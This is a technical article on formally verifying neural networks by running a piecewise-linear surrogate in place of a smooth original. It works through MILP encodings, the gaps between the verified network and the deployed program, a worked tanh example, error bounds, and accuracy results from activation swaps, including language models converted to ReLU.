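# Running the verified piecewise-linear network in place of the smooth original

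## The proposal and the gaps between a proof and a running program

Neural network verification uses mathematical proofs to establish how trained neural networks behave. A proof covers every input in a region, while a test covers only the inputs somebody tried. The tools that give the most conclusive answers work on networks built from straight-line pieces, but many trained networks contain smooth curves such as tanh and GELU. Engineers who want a proof about a smooth network therefore often build a copy from straight-line pieces, called a piecewise-linear surrogate, and prove the property for that. They then have to show that the result also holds for the original. One proposal is to skip this step by running the surrogate instead.

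### Networks, properties and exact answers

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a matrix of weights $A$, adds a list of constants $b$, and applies an activation function $f$ to every number that results, so that its output is $f(Ax+b)$. Without activation functions the whole stack would collapse into a single linear map. The commonest straight-line activation is ReLU, which returns $\max(x,0)$: zero for negative inputs, the input itself otherwise. The hyperbolic tangent,

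$$\tanh(x)=\frac{e^{x}-e^{-x}}{e^{x}+e^{-x}},$$

is an S-shaped curve running from −1 to 1, and the sigmoid is a similar curve from 0 to 1. GELU and SiLU, both common in language models, are rounded relatives of ReLU.

Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs, three ReLU neurons and one output:

$$y = 0.24\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.33x_1+0.2x_2)+0.84\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-0.1x_1+1.13x_2)+0.97\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1.03x_1-1.03x_2)+0.07$$

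It returns 3.049 for the inputs (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9). It looks like a network that has learned to pick the larger of two numbers.

A safety property requires every input in a given region to produce an output in a given set. One possible property here is that for all inputs between 0 and 10, the output never exceeds the larger input by 0.5 or more. Both of Bollig's points satisfy it comfortably, but the network returns 10.853 at (10, 0), so the property is false. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) cites a real property of the same form for an aircraft collision-avoidance network, which must not advise "clear of conflict" if the intruder is directly ahead and closing.

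A verifier is sound if it never reports that a false property is true. An exact verifier, also called a complete verifier, is sound and, given enough time, either proves the property for the whole region or returns a counterexample such as (10, 0). An inexact verifier may also return "unknown".

### One binary variable per bend

Exact verification of ReLU networks is possible because a ReLU fits into mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), which is optimisation with linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose a neuron's input $x$ lies between a negative bound $l$ and a positive bound $u$, and let $a$ be a variable that can only be 0 or 1. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, write $y=\max(x,0)$ as four inequalities:

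$$y\ge x,\qquad y\ge 0,\qquad y\le x-l(1-a),\qquad y\le u\,a.$$

If $a=1$, the third inequality becomes $y\le x$. Combined with $y\ge x$, this gives $y=x$, and $y\ge 0$ then rules out negative inputs. If $a=0$, the fourth becomes $y\le 0$, so $y=0$, and $y\ge x$ rules out positive inputs. The bounds $l$ and $u$ ensure that the inequality not needed in each case adds no restriction. For example, when $a=0$ the third becomes $y\le x-l$, which holds because $x$ is never below $l$.

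In Bollig's example, both network inputs range from 0 to 10. The first neuron's input is never negative over this square, so that neuron needs no binary variable. The second neuron's input runs from −1 to 11.3 and the third's from −10.3 to 10.3, so each needs one. This gives four on/off combinations, each an ordinary linear program. The solver looks for a violation, which is a point where the output exceeds both network inputs by at least 0.5. In the two combinations with the second neuron on, the output exceeds the larger input by at most 0.07. With the second and third neurons both off, only the point (0, 0) remains, and the output there is 0.07. With the second off and the third on, the output is $1.0783x_1-0.9511x_2+0.07$, and the solver finds violations such as (10, 0). If none of the four programs had a solution, that would have proved that the network has no violation in the square.

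*ReLU Networks as Surrogate Models in Mixed-Integer Linear Programs* (2019) notes that this encoding's output always equals the network's. The encoding needs one binary variable per hidden node. The number of combinations can double with every added neuron, and the general problem is NP-complete. Good bounds help a lot, because a neuron that stays on or off throughout the region doesn't add combinations. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs this way. For one classifier of handwritten digits, they determined for every test image whether an attacker could fool it with pixel changes of up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker could do so on 4.38% of the images. But verification can still take a long time. In *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (2017), Ehlers proved in under two minutes that changing pixels away from the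 image's edges by up to 8% each would not turn a particular 3 into a 4. At 12%, the same tool had not finished after four hours.

Other piecewise-linear activations work too. Hard tanh, which follows the line $y=x$ between −1 and 1 and is flat outside, equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-1$, so two binary variables are enough to encode it. *Extending Neural Network Verification* (Antal, Masara and Ábrahám, 2023) extends a different exact method, which splits the set of possible values at each bend, to hard tanh, hard sigmoid and leaky ReLU. An obvious candidate surrogate for a tanh network therefore keeps the weights and replaces tanh with hard tanh.

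Tanh itself has no finite encoding of this kind. Once the binary variables are fixed, the linear constraints describe a polyhedron, whose projection onto the input-output plane is a polygon, all or part of a straight line, or a single point. Finitely many binary variables give finitely many such pieces. The pieces can form a curve only if each is straight or a point, and the graph of tanh contains no straight segment, so finitely many pieces cannot form it.

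A richer logic with exponentials can express tanh, but nobody knows whether an algorithm can decide every question in it. In *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023) proved that deciding all verification queries for networks with sigmoid and tanh is equivalent to a problem Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s: whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers with addition, multiplication, order and the exponential function. In *On the elementary theory of the real exponential field*, Berarducci and Gallinaro (2026) give a new proof that such an algorithm exists if Schanuel's conjecture, an open problem in number theory, is true. *Tameness and Complexity in Quantum Field Theory and Gravity* (September 2026) still listed decidability as a conjecture.

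This obstacle affects only properties that hold or fail by a tiny margin. *Verisig* (2018), a method for checking control systems that contain sigmoid networks, relies on the fact that the question becomes decidable once every constraint has a small tolerance. A property that holds with some margin can therefore, in principle, be verified for the smooth original as well. Isac and colleagues point out that the version with a tolerance is NP-complete, the same class as exact verification of ReLU networks. In practice, scale has been the stronger argument for piecewise-linear networks. Ehlers mentions earlier work on curved activations that handled networks of 6 nodes, and another study that struggled at 26. Newer tools accept larger smooth networks, though Isac and colleagues knew of none that was guaranteed to finish with a correct answer.

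### Four objects in a chain

Talk of "the network" hides at least four different things.

| Object | What it is | Gap to the next object |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth original | The trained network with curved activations, as a function on real numbers | Transfer gap: the two networks have different activations |
| Surrogate over the real numbers | A network with the same or similar weights and straight-line activations | Implementation gap: computers round, and the order of a sum matters |
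| Floating-point program | Code that computes the surrogate in finite precision | Compilation gap: compilers and libraries choose the actual operations |
| Compiled binary | The instructions that the processor executes | |

The transfer gap is the difference in output between the smooth original and its surrogate. A proof about the surrogate must allow for the largest gap over the region if it is to apply to the original. The gap depends on the weights as much as on the activation curves, because later layers can magnify a small mismatch in an early one.

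The second gap arises because arithmetic in floating point, the standard finite-precision format, rounds after each operation, so $(a+b)+c$ and $a+(b+c)$ can differ. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) treats the real-number, 32-bit and 8-bit versions of one network as separate interpretations, and warns that robustness of the real-number version does not imply robustness of the 32-bit version. Computing more precisely inside the verifier does not close this gap because, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues, it still verifies the real-number network unless the deployed program uses the same precision.

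Cordeiro and colleagues use "implementation gap" for everything that separates the verified object from the running program, including compilation. They also find a smaller gap near the start, where most verifiers read the network from an ONNX file. ONNX is an exchange format that neither formally defines what its operators compute nor fixes the order of operations, so two programs can both follow the file correctly and still produce different outputs.

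### The argument in premises

With the chain in view, the case for running the surrogate is short.

1. An exact verifier has proved that the surrogate's output lies in the safe set for every input in the region.
2. The surrogate is what runs.
3. Therefore the output of what runs lies in the safe set for every input in the region, and nobody needs to bound the transfer gap.

In the usual approach, an engineer keeps the smooth original and has to show that the two networks differ by at most some $\delta$ everywhere in the region, and then prove the property of the surrogate with a margin of $\delta$. If the output must stay below 10 and the networks can differ by 0.2, the engineer has to prove that the surrogate stays below 9.8. Sometimes the surrogate satisfies the property but not with that margin, and the attempt fails even though the original may be safe. Running the surrogate instead removes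 the need for both the bound and the margin.

The inference is valid, but its second premise is ambiguous. If "the surrogate" means the function on real numbers, as it does in the first premise, then premise 2 is false as it stands, because what runs is the binary. The repair has the same form as the usual route, but applies to the surrogate and the binary. It requires showing that the binary's output stays within some $\eta$ of the surrogate's for every input the machine can represent in the region, and proving the property with a margin of $\eta$. Running the surrogate therefore removes the first gap in the table and leaves the other two. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports calls for the more radical answer of verifying the executed artefact itself.

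This is still a gain, since anyone who deploys the smooth original also has to deal with rounding and compilation. The size of the gain depends on how $\eta$ compares with $\delta$. For a network that picks a class or an action, even a tiny $\eta$ can matter where two options score almost the same, because rounding may flip the choice.

Premise 1 is also somewhat doubtful, because verifiers round their calculations too. Ehlers's tool, Planet, computes in double precision and compensates only with a fixed safety margin of 0.0001 in its comparisons. A verifier can instead produce a certificate for a simpler program to check, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that the checker built into Marabou, a widely used verifier, also uses floating point.

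The conclusion also covers only the specified property. A collision-avoidance network that always advised a left turn would satisfy the rule about intruders ahead, since it would never advise "clear of conflict". How well the surrogate still does its job must be tested separately, and many users will decide whether to use it mainly on those results.

### Changing the network or carrying the error

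Ehlers described this idea in the conclusion of his 2017 paper. Developers who want to train with a more advanced activation, such as the exponential linear unit, which follows $e^x-1$ for negative inputs, could learn an initial model with it, approximate that model with ReLU nodes, and fine-tune the result by further training. The final model would then be easier to verify. The further training, or refitting, lets the surrogate recover accuracy lost in the swap, but it also changes the weights, so the proof has to come last. Ehlers did not test this proposal, and both of his case studies used networks that were piecewise linear from the start. He added that machine-learning practitioners did not commonly modify a network in this way during training, but that this might change as verification became more practical.

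The main alternative leaves the network alone and puts the mismatch into the proof. Schwartz, Nagesh and colleagues (2026), in *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions*, replace each curve $\psi$ by a straight-line approximation $\hat\psi$ plus an error variable:

$$z=\hat\psi(\alpha)+\epsilon,\qquad -e\le\epsilon\le e,$$

where $\alpha$ is the unit's input and $e$ is the largest distance between the curve and its approximation over the inputs the unit can receive. The solver may choose any $\epsilon$ within its limits at every unit, so each behaviour of the smooth original is among those it considers. If no choice breaks the property, the original satisfies it. If some choice does, the result may be a false alarm, a combination of errors that the real curves never produce.

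To decide where extra pieces help most, Schwartz and colleagues track how errors travel. Let $\Lambda$ be the steepest slope of $\psi$. If the original feeds a unit $z$ and the approximated network feeds it $\hat z$, then

$$|\psi(z)-\hat\psi(\hat z)|\le e+\Lambda|z-\hat z|.$$

Applying this layer by layer, and multiplying by the absolute values of the weights between layers, bounds the output error by a weighted sum of the errors at the units. The same sum bounds the transfer gap of a surrogate built from those approximations. The bound is pessimistic, as they acknowledge, because it assumes the steepest slope everywhere and ignores errors that cancel. They use it only to divide a fixed number of pieces among the units.

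Their experiments show how much the error variables widen the computed output range. One small network had learned to multiply two numbers. When both inputs lie within 0.01 of zero, the true product varies by only 0.0002, yet with an average of five pieces per unit the computed range was 0.964 wide. If the network had learned its task at all well, the error variables caused nearly all of that width. On a weather-forecasting network with about 22,000 parameters, dividing the pieces cleverly cut the width from 0.715 to 0.511. On a network with about 53,000 parameters, the solver ran out of time for all but the smallest budgets of pieces. These networks are hard cases because every unit has its own learned curve, whereas Schwartz and colleagues say that five pieces approximate tanh or sigmoid well. The experiments are also not fully sound, because the program measured each $e$ only on a grid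 of 1,000 points. Schwartz and colleagues had derived a correction for what happens between the points, but they judged it negligible in the cases they inspected and left it out. More pieces would narrow the ranges and the correction would restore soundness, but either would make solving take longer.

An engineer who runs the surrogate gives up the trained and tested original. Accuracy figures, field experience and any approval obtained with the original must be established again, and refitting requires access to training data. However, the verifier's answer is exact for the real-number surrogate, and any counterexample is an input on which that surrogate fails. Using error variables instead lets the engineer keep the original and its record, but the analysis is no longer exact and each linear piece adds solving time. Neither approach alone verifies the compiled program. The surrogate has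 a small advantage there because a computer evaluates ReLU by comparing two numbers and keeping one, which involves no rounding. A program that uses tanh usually relies on a mathematical library, and Cordeiro and colleagues note that mainstream compilers supply versions that are only approximately rounded.

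## A small tanh network with its activations swapped

A network with one input and two tanh units is small enough to check by hand, and it already shows most of what the swap does. The units receive $x$ and $2x$, and the output weights are 2 and −1:

$$f(x)=2\tanh(x)-\tanh(2x).$$

The surrogate keeps the weights and replaces tanh by hard tanh, written $H$, which clips its input to the range −1 to 1:

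$$g(x)=2H(x)-H(2x).$$

Suppose $x$ is a scaled sensor reading and a device sounds an alarm whenever the output reaches 0.7. The safety property requires an alarm for every reading from 1 to 2, so the output must be at least 0.7 throughout that range.

### A false property becomes true

For readings from 1 to 2, both $x$ and $2x$ are at least 1, so both hard tanh units return 1 and $g(x)=2-1=1$. The surrogate satisfies the property by a margin of 0.3. An exact verifier doesn't need a binary variable to prove this, because neither unit crosses a bend inside the region.

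The smooth original violates the property. At $x=1$ its output is $2\times0.7616-0.9640$, or about 0.559. From there it rises steadily with $x$, but it does not reach 0.7 until $x$ is about 1.23.

The surrogate reaches 0.7 much earlier, at 0.85, because it follows the line $2x-1$ between 0.5 and 1. An engineer who deploys $g$ therefore gets a device that satisfies the property but also sounds the alarm for readings between 0.85 and 1.23, where the original would not. The property requires the new alarms from 1 upwards, but not those between 0.85 and 1. Whether these extra alarms matter depends on how much harm a false alarm does. If readings are spread evenly from 0 to 2, the two networks make the same decision on 81% of them.

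### How far apart the two networks are

For a single unit, hard tanh and tanh differ most at inputs of 1 and −1, where the clipping begins. The difference there is $1-\tanh(1)$, about 0.238. The output weights have absolute values 2 and 1, so the transfer gap between the two networks' outputs is at most three times that, or about 0.715.

The true gap is smaller. The difference between the outputs is

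$$g(x)-f(x)=2\,[H(x)-\tanh(x)]-[H(2x)-\tanh(2x)].$$

For positive $x$ both brackets are positive, so the errors partly cancel. The first error peaks at $x=1$ and the second at $x=0.5$. The largest difference, about 0.441, is at $x=1$, where the second unit contributes almost nothing.

Since $g$ equals 1 throughout the region, the true gap implies that $f$ is at least $1-0.441=0.559$ there, which is its exact minimum. The quick bound implies only that $f$ is at least 0.285. Both figures are below 0.7, so the proof does not transfer to $f$, which is the correct result because the property is false for $f$.

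### Finer pieces bring the violation back

A surrogate can follow tanh more closely if it joins points on the curve with short straight chords. The error of a chord has a standard bound. Let $p$ be the chord that joins the points of a curve $\psi$ at $a$ and at $b=a+h$. For a given $x$ between them, choose the constant $K$ so that

$$\varphi(t)=\psi(t)-p(t)-K(t-a)(t-b)$$

is zero at $t=x$. It is also zero at $a$ and $b$. Between two zeros of a smooth function the slope must vanish somewhere, so $\varphi'$ has at least two zeros and $\varphi''$ has at least one, at some point $\xi$. The chord is straight and has second derivative zero, while the last term has second derivative $2K$, so $\psi''(\xi)=2K$. Putting this back into $\varphi(x)=0$ gives

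$$\psi(x)-p(x)=\tfrac12\,\psi''(\xi)\,(x-a)(x-b).$$

The product $(x-a)(x-b)$ is largest in size halfway between $a$ and $b$, where it reaches $h^2/4$. Hence

$$|\psi(x)-p(x)|\le\frac{h^2}{8}\max|\psi''|.$$

For tanh, the second derivative is $-2t(1-t^2)$ with $t=\tanh(x)$. Its absolute value peaks at $t=1/\sqrt3$, where it is about 0.770. Chords of width 0.25 therefore keep each unit's error below about 0.006 and the output's error below about 0.018.

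This finer surrogate has breakpoints at every multiple of 0.25, where it agrees exactly with tanh. At $x=1$ the two units receive 1 and 2, which are both breakpoints, so the surrogate's output is 0.559, the same as the original's, and it also fails the property.

| | Smooth original | Hard tanh surrogate | Surrogate with chords of width 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest output for $x$ from 1 to 2 | 0.559 | 1 | 0.559 |
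| Reading at which the alarm starts | 1.231 | 0.85 | 1.234 |
| Largest difference from the original | 0 | 0.441 | at most 0.018 |
| Property | false | true | false |

The coarse surrogate passes only because it differs enough from the original. Any surrogate with the property must output at least 0.7 at $x=1$, so it must differ from the original there by at least 0.141. A successful proof about a surrogate is therefore not evidence that the surrogate is faithful to the original.

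Multiplying both input weights of the original by 1.25 is another way to obtain the property. The resulting network is still smooth, and its output is 0.70995 at $x=1$ and rises from there, so it narrowly satisfies the property. Chords of width 0.25 are too coarse to prove this, because the possible error of 0.018 exceeds the margin. Chords of width 0.125 reduce the possible error to 0.0045, so the proof carries over to the smooth network, but they require twice as many pieces.

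### What more pieces cost the solver

Halving the width of the chords should divide the error by four, and measured errors fall by nearly that much. *Flex-SFU* (Reggiani, Andri and Cavigelli, 2023) describes a hardware unit that computes activation functions from straight-line pieces. Over a set of common functions, each doubling of the number of breakpoints cut the largest error by a factor of 3.8 on average. Placing the breakpoints unevenly also reduces the error. Tanh bends most at inputs near 0.66 and −0.66 and is almost flat beyond 3, so a piece reduces the error more near the bends than in the tails. For GELU with five breakpoints, uneven placement cut the mean squared error sevenfold.

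Schwartz and colleagues prove that any continuous function with $k$ pieces, where $k$ is at least 2, equals a constant plus a weighted sum of $k$ ReLUs. Tools built for ReLU networks can therefore handle such a function, but the number of binary variables grows in proportion to the number of pieces. In the worked example, with chords of width 0.25, three bends of the first unit and seven of the second fall inside the region. That makes ten binary variables and 1,024 combinations, whereas hard tanh needed no binary variables. Only eight of the combinations can occur here, because a single number $x$ determines the inputs of both units. A network with many inputs doesn't have this restriction.

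According to *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (2022), the number of constraints grows exponentially from layer to layer when each curve is approximated with several pieces. This is why most approximate verifiers use one line above each curve and one below it. They give up exactness for speed, and can fail to prove anything as a result. Antal and colleagues ran an exact and an approximate analysis on eight small ReLU networks that keep a drone hovering, checking two properties for each. The exact method proved nine of the 16 cases, refuted three, and ran out of time on the other four after 48 hours. The approximate method computed every set of possible outputs in about a minute or less, but proved none of the properties.

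Exact analysis also tends to be faster on a smaller region, because fewer units usually straddle a bend. Another of their networks classifies sonar echoes and has a hard sigmoid near its output. For one echo, the analysis took 206 seconds when every input could change by up to 0.01, and 1.3 seconds when the limit was 0.001.

### Errors that grow from layer to layer

In a deeper network, the layer-by-layer bound of Schwartz and colleagues becomes simple for tanh, whose steepest slope is 1. Let every unit have an approximation error of at most $e$, and let the absolute values of the weights entering any unit add up to at most $w$. After $L$ hidden layers, the mismatch at any unit is at most

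$$e\,(1+w+w^2+\dots+w^{L-1}).$$

The output layer multiplies this by the sum of the absolute values of its own weights.

If $w$ is 0.5, the sum never exceeds $2e$ at any depth. If $w$ is 3, chords with an error of 0.006 give a bound of 0.024 after two layers, 0.078 after three, 0.24 after four and 0.73 after five. After six layers the bound is 2.2, which is useless because two tanh outputs can never differ by more than 2. With hard tanh, the bound exceeds 2 after three layers. A $w$ of 3 isn't large, since a unit with 100 inputs reaches it with weights of average size 0.03.

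Using more pieces can hold the bound down. At $w=3$, each added layer roughly triples the bound, and offsetting that takes about 1.7 times as many pieces per unit, because the error falls with the square of the width of each piece. The solver then has to handle more layers and more bends in each. The true gap may be far smaller, but a proof can rely only on the gap the engineer can bound.

### What swaps have cost in accuracy

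Most published figures for small networks come from chip designers, who replace tanh to save circuitry and don't prove anything about the resulting network. None of the studies below puts hard tanh or hard sigmoid into a trained network without also changing something else, so their figures are only indirect evidence about replacing $f$ with $g$.

Abdelsalam, Langlois and Cheriet (2016), in *Accurate and Efficient Hyperbolic Tangent Activation Function on FPGA*, ran an experiment fairly close to replacing a smooth network with a piecewise-linear one. They trained handwritten-digit classifiers with exact tanh, then tested them with approximations of tanh whose maximum error was known.

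| Largest error of the approximation | One hidden layer | Ten hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 82.5% |
| 0.01 | 77.5% | 81.1% |
| 0.02 | 72.8% | 73.4% |
| 0.04 | 57.9% | 47.5% |

The deeper network lost more, which is consistent with the bound. Hard tanh has a largest error of 0.238, about six times the worst case in this table. That is a reason for concern, but these classifiers were weak to begin with, and the largest error is a crude measure. Hard tanh is almost exact near zero and far from zero, and is badly off only around 1 and −1, so the damage depends on the inputs a network's units usually receive. It also depends on the task. In the same study, a breast-cancer classifier with three hidden units scored 95.8% at every error level.

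In *Design Space Exploration of Neural Network Activation Function Circuits*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2018) put one coarse staircase version of tanh into three trained image classifiers without retraining them. The smallest, a digit classifier that scored 96.15%, lost 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. A larger network for small photographs lost 1.96 points, and an even larger one for the 1,000-class ImageNet collection lost 7.83. Yang and colleagues conclude that networks are generally insensitive to the precision of their activations, which is hard to reconcile with the 7.83-point loss. But when they did the same with SELU, a scaled relative of the exponential linear unit, the ImageNet network gained 0.37 points.

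With enough pieces the loss nearly disappears. Reggiani and colleagues replaced the activations in about 600 trained ImageNet classifiers by straight-line versions, again without retraining. The mean loss was 25.95 points with four breakpoints, 0.87 with eight and 0.26 with 16. With 32, no network lost more than 0.30 points. The collection probably includes networks that used ReLU all along, which straight pieces copy perfectly, so the averages may flatter the swap. (Conversions of large language models have a literature of their own.)

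Several of the other reports concern LSTMs, networks that read a sequence step by step and carry a memory along, with sigmoid units as gates. *C-LSTM* (2018) replaced sigmoid and tanh with 22-piece functions and reports a negligible loss. A survey, *Deep Neural Network Approximation for Custom Hardware* (2019), lists one LSTM that lost 0.63 points on a speech-recognition task after a similar change, and several recurrent networks with negligible losses. These results are of limited use for verification, because swapping the activations doesn't make an LSTM piecewise linear. An LSTM multiplies its gates by other signals, and the product of two straight-line functions is generally curved, so the exact methods for ReLU networks don't apply to it directly.

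### Refitting, or straight pieces from the start

An engineer can swap the activations without retraining, refit the network after the swap, or train with piecewise-linear activations from the beginning. Swapping alone needs no training data and takes minutes. The studies above suggest that it preserves accuracy when the pieces are fine but may reduce it when they are as coarse as hard tanh. Exact verification, however, is easier with fewer pieces.

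The result of refitting depends on whether the engineer fits the surrogate to the original's decisions or to correct labels. In the worked example, multiplying both input weights of $g$ by 0.69 moves the start of its alarm from 0.85 to 1.23, and $g$ then agrees with the original on every reading. But its output at $x=1$ falls to 0.38, so the property fails. Any surrogate that copies all of the original's decisions also copies its violation. Refitting to correct labels, with the alarm on for readings of 1 and above, avoids copying the violation.

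There is little direct evidence on retraining a network after such a swap. *DietCNN* (2023) reports a parallel case, though it replaced a network's ordinary arithmetic rather than a smooth activation. A small digit classifier lost 6% in accuracy when its calculations had to use a restricted set of symbols, and three more passes through the training data recovered the loss. Yang and colleagues left out retraining because it might have hidden the losses they wanted to measure.

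Hard tanh can also stall training. Training uses slopes to adjust weights, and the slope of hard tanh is zero outside the range −1 to 1, so a unit whose input falls outside that range on every training example receives no correction. *Quantized Neural Networks* (2016) reports this effect in networks with one-bit weights and activations, which used the slope of hard tanh during training. Late in training, most of the slopes were zero and the weights stopped changing. Widening the sloped range and retraining gained 1.5 points on an ImageNet network. An engineer refitting a hard tanh surrogate could try the same change, but the verifier would also have to use the wider function.

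A network trained with piecewise-linear activations from the start needs no replacement, so it has no transfer gap. *Improving Accuracy of Binary Neural Networks using Unbalanced Activation Distribution* (2020) trained a small image classifier ten times with each of two such activations. Mean accuracy was 88.55% with hard tanh and 89.21% with ReLU6, a ReLU capped at 6. The tanh network that Yang and colleagues trained on the same photographs scored 87.17%. The networks and training differed, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but hard tanh evidently doesn't ruin the accuracy of such a classifier.

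Qian, Ling and Schiele (2026), in *Energy Efficient LSTM Accelerators for Embedded FPGAs through Parameterised Architecture Design*, trained a small LSTM with hard tanh and hard sigmoid to predict traffic speed. Its mean squared error was 0.040, 78% below that of an earlier design with tanh and sigmoid. The improvement can't be credited to the activations, because the new design's training also accounted for rounding, unlike the earlier one's.

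The usual hard sigmoid has a slope of 1/6 between −3 and 3. The chip's 8-bit numbers cannot represent 1/6, so Qian and colleagues used 1/8 and kept the limits at −3 and 3. The line now reaches only 0.875 at the upper limit, where the function jumps to 1. A verifier that used the textbook hard sigmoid would be analysing a different network, and its proof might not hold for the one on the chip.

One result seems to count against training with an approximation. When Abdelsalam and colleagues trained a digit classifier with a version of tanh that was off by at most 0.001, its accuracy on the training data was 31.1%, compared with 68.1% for exact tanh. Yet an error of that size did not reduce accuracy when they introduced it only at test time. Training with the rougher approximations also stopped early. The low accuracy probably came from how the training procedure handled the approximation, not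 from a limit on what such a network can represent.

### Why train a smooth network at all

One reason to train a smooth network first, even when the engineer will deploy a piecewise-linear one, is that smooth networks are easier to train. In *Uni-SFU*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) credit smooth activations with better training stability. Reggiani and colleagues mention the "dying ReLU" effect, in which a unit's input stays negative, so its slope stays zero and it stops learning. According to the 2019 survey, ReLU often diverges in recurrent networks, partly because its output has no upper limit.

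These are mainly arguments against plain ReLU. Hard tanh has an upper limit, leaky ReLU keeps a small slope for negative inputs, and both are piecewise linear. Tanh also has a training problem, since its slope shrinks towards zero for large inputs, and the 2020 paper on binary networks gives this as the reason ReLU overtook it. The accuracy gained from a smooth activation depends on the task, and one direct comparison of ReLU and GELU comes from aircraft collision avoidance. For a new small feed-forward network that needs a proof, the engineer should probably try a piecewise-linear activation first.

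Often, though, the engineer who needs the proof inherits a network that somebody else trained, perhaps on data they cannot share. Such networks increasingly use smooth activations. Reggiani and colleagues examined more than 700 image and language models and found that ReLU was the dominant activation from 2015 to 2017, but by 2021 its share had fallen to 20.7%, while SiLU and GELU together accounted for 44.2%. Without the data, the engineer cannot refit to correct labels, but can still swap the activations without refitting or take the usual approach of bounding the gap.

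Some tasks also need derivatives. One of the test networks of Schwartz and colleagues solves the heat equation, which relates the rate at which temperature changes over time to its second derivative in space. A piecewise-linear network's second derivative is zero everywhere except at its bends, where it is undefined, so training the network directly on that equation would push it towards a temperature that never changes. A smooth network can learn the solution, and a piecewise-linear surrogate can replace it afterwards if users need only the temperatures. If they also need slopes, for example to calculate the flow of heat, the swap does more harm. In the worked example, the slope of $f$ never exceeds 0.84, while $g$ has a slope of 2 between 0.5 and 1. Finer chords help more slowly here, since halving their width only halves the bound on the slope error.

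### The original's test record

A test result for $f$ applies to its replacement $g$ only if the transfer gap is too small to change the decision. In the worked example, switching to hard tanh can shift the output by up to 0.441. A test in which $f$ produced no alarm still counts for $g$ if the output was below 0.259, which covers positive readings up to about 0.62. A test in which $f$ produced an alarm would carry over only if the output were at least 1.141, which $f$ never reaches. With the finer surrogate, whose gap is 0.018, every test carries over except those at readings between about 1.20 and 1.27. For a deep network, the provable gap is usually so large that hardly any tests would carry over, so it is sensible to rerun them all.

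Good results from other networks are no substitute for testing the swap on the network itself. Reggiani and colleagues found that with eight breakpoints, 80% of the classifiers they tested lost less than 0.1 points, but one lost 77.58. Ten harmless swaps would therefore not rule out a large loss on the next network.

An unchanged accuracy score isn't enough either, because the two networks can make different kinds of errors. Suppose the correct alarm threshold in the example were 1.04, halfway between the two networks' thresholds, and readings were again spread evenly from 0 to 2. Both networks would be right about 90% of the time, but all of the original's errors would be missed alarms and all of the surrogate's would be false alarms.

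Rerunning stored test inputs takes little effort. Evidence from service is harder to replace because it includes situations that nobody thought to store and operators' experience of when the device tends to be wrong. For a controller, even a complete recording of past inputs is not enough, because a network that acts differently will then receive different inputs.

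## Language models converted from smooth activations to ReLU

Language models are the largest networks in which engineers have replaced smooth activations with ReLU. They did this for speed, because a program can skip every multiplication by one of ReLU's zeros. None of these projects formally verified its converted models, but their results still matter for verification because they show how much the swap degrades networks with billions of parameters and how much of the loss refitting recovers.

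### Which activation changes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. The activation function sits in the feed-forward block. Most recent models use a gated version of this block:

$$y=\big(\sigma(xW_g)\odot xW_u\big)W_d,$$

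where $x$ describes the token, the three $W$s are weight matrices, $\sigma$ is the activation, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists number by number. With SiLU as $\sigma$, the design has the name SwiGLU.

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *ReLU Strikes Back*, converted two 7-billion-parameter models, Falcon and Llama. They replaced GELU with ReLU in Falcon, which has no gate, and SiLU with ReLU inside Llama's gate. They then trained both models on another 30 billion tokens of web text, about 3% of the trillion tokens in Llama's original training. The share of activation outputs equal to zero rose from 1% to 94% in Falcon and from 0% to 62% in Llama.

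Conversion does not make a gated model piecewise linear because, as in the LSTMs, an open ReLU gate still multiplies one linear function of $x$ by another. Falcon's converted block is piecewise linear, but the attention part still contains exponentials and products, and the normalisation between layers divides by a quantity that depends on the input. An exact verifier for ReLU networks therefore could not verify any of these models as a whole.

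### Scores before the swap and after refitting

Two projects did more than replace the smooth activation with ReLU. In *ProSparse*, Song, Han and colleagues (2024) put ReLU into the gate of Llama 2 and added a penalty on large activations, which they raised gradually during further training. At the end they also set small positive activations to zero, which creates a jump at the cut-off that a verifier would have to encode. In *Turbo Sparse*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2024) applied ReLU to both $xW_g$ and $xW_u$ in two models from Mistral.

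| Model | Converted by | Further training, in tokens | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | Mirzadeh and colleagues | 30 billion | 66.8 | 65.2 |
| Llama 7B | Mirzadeh and colleagues | 30 billion | 68.4 | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | Song, Han and colleagues | 89 billion | 38.0 | 38.5 |
| Mistral 7B | Song, Xie and colleagues | up to 150 billion | 61.6 | 63.7 |
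| Mixtral 47B | Song, Xie and colleagues | up to 150 billion | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The three projects used different sets of tests, so only the two scores within a row are comparable.

The gains in the lower rows probably come from the training data, not ReLU. *ProSparse* included instruction data in its further training. The Turbo Sparse models went through a final round of training that included mathematical word problems, and Mistral's score on GSM8K, a test made of such problems, rose from 40.2 to 50.8. The average of the other five tests was 66.1 before the conversion and 66.2 after it. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, the score fell from 79.2 to 76.2.

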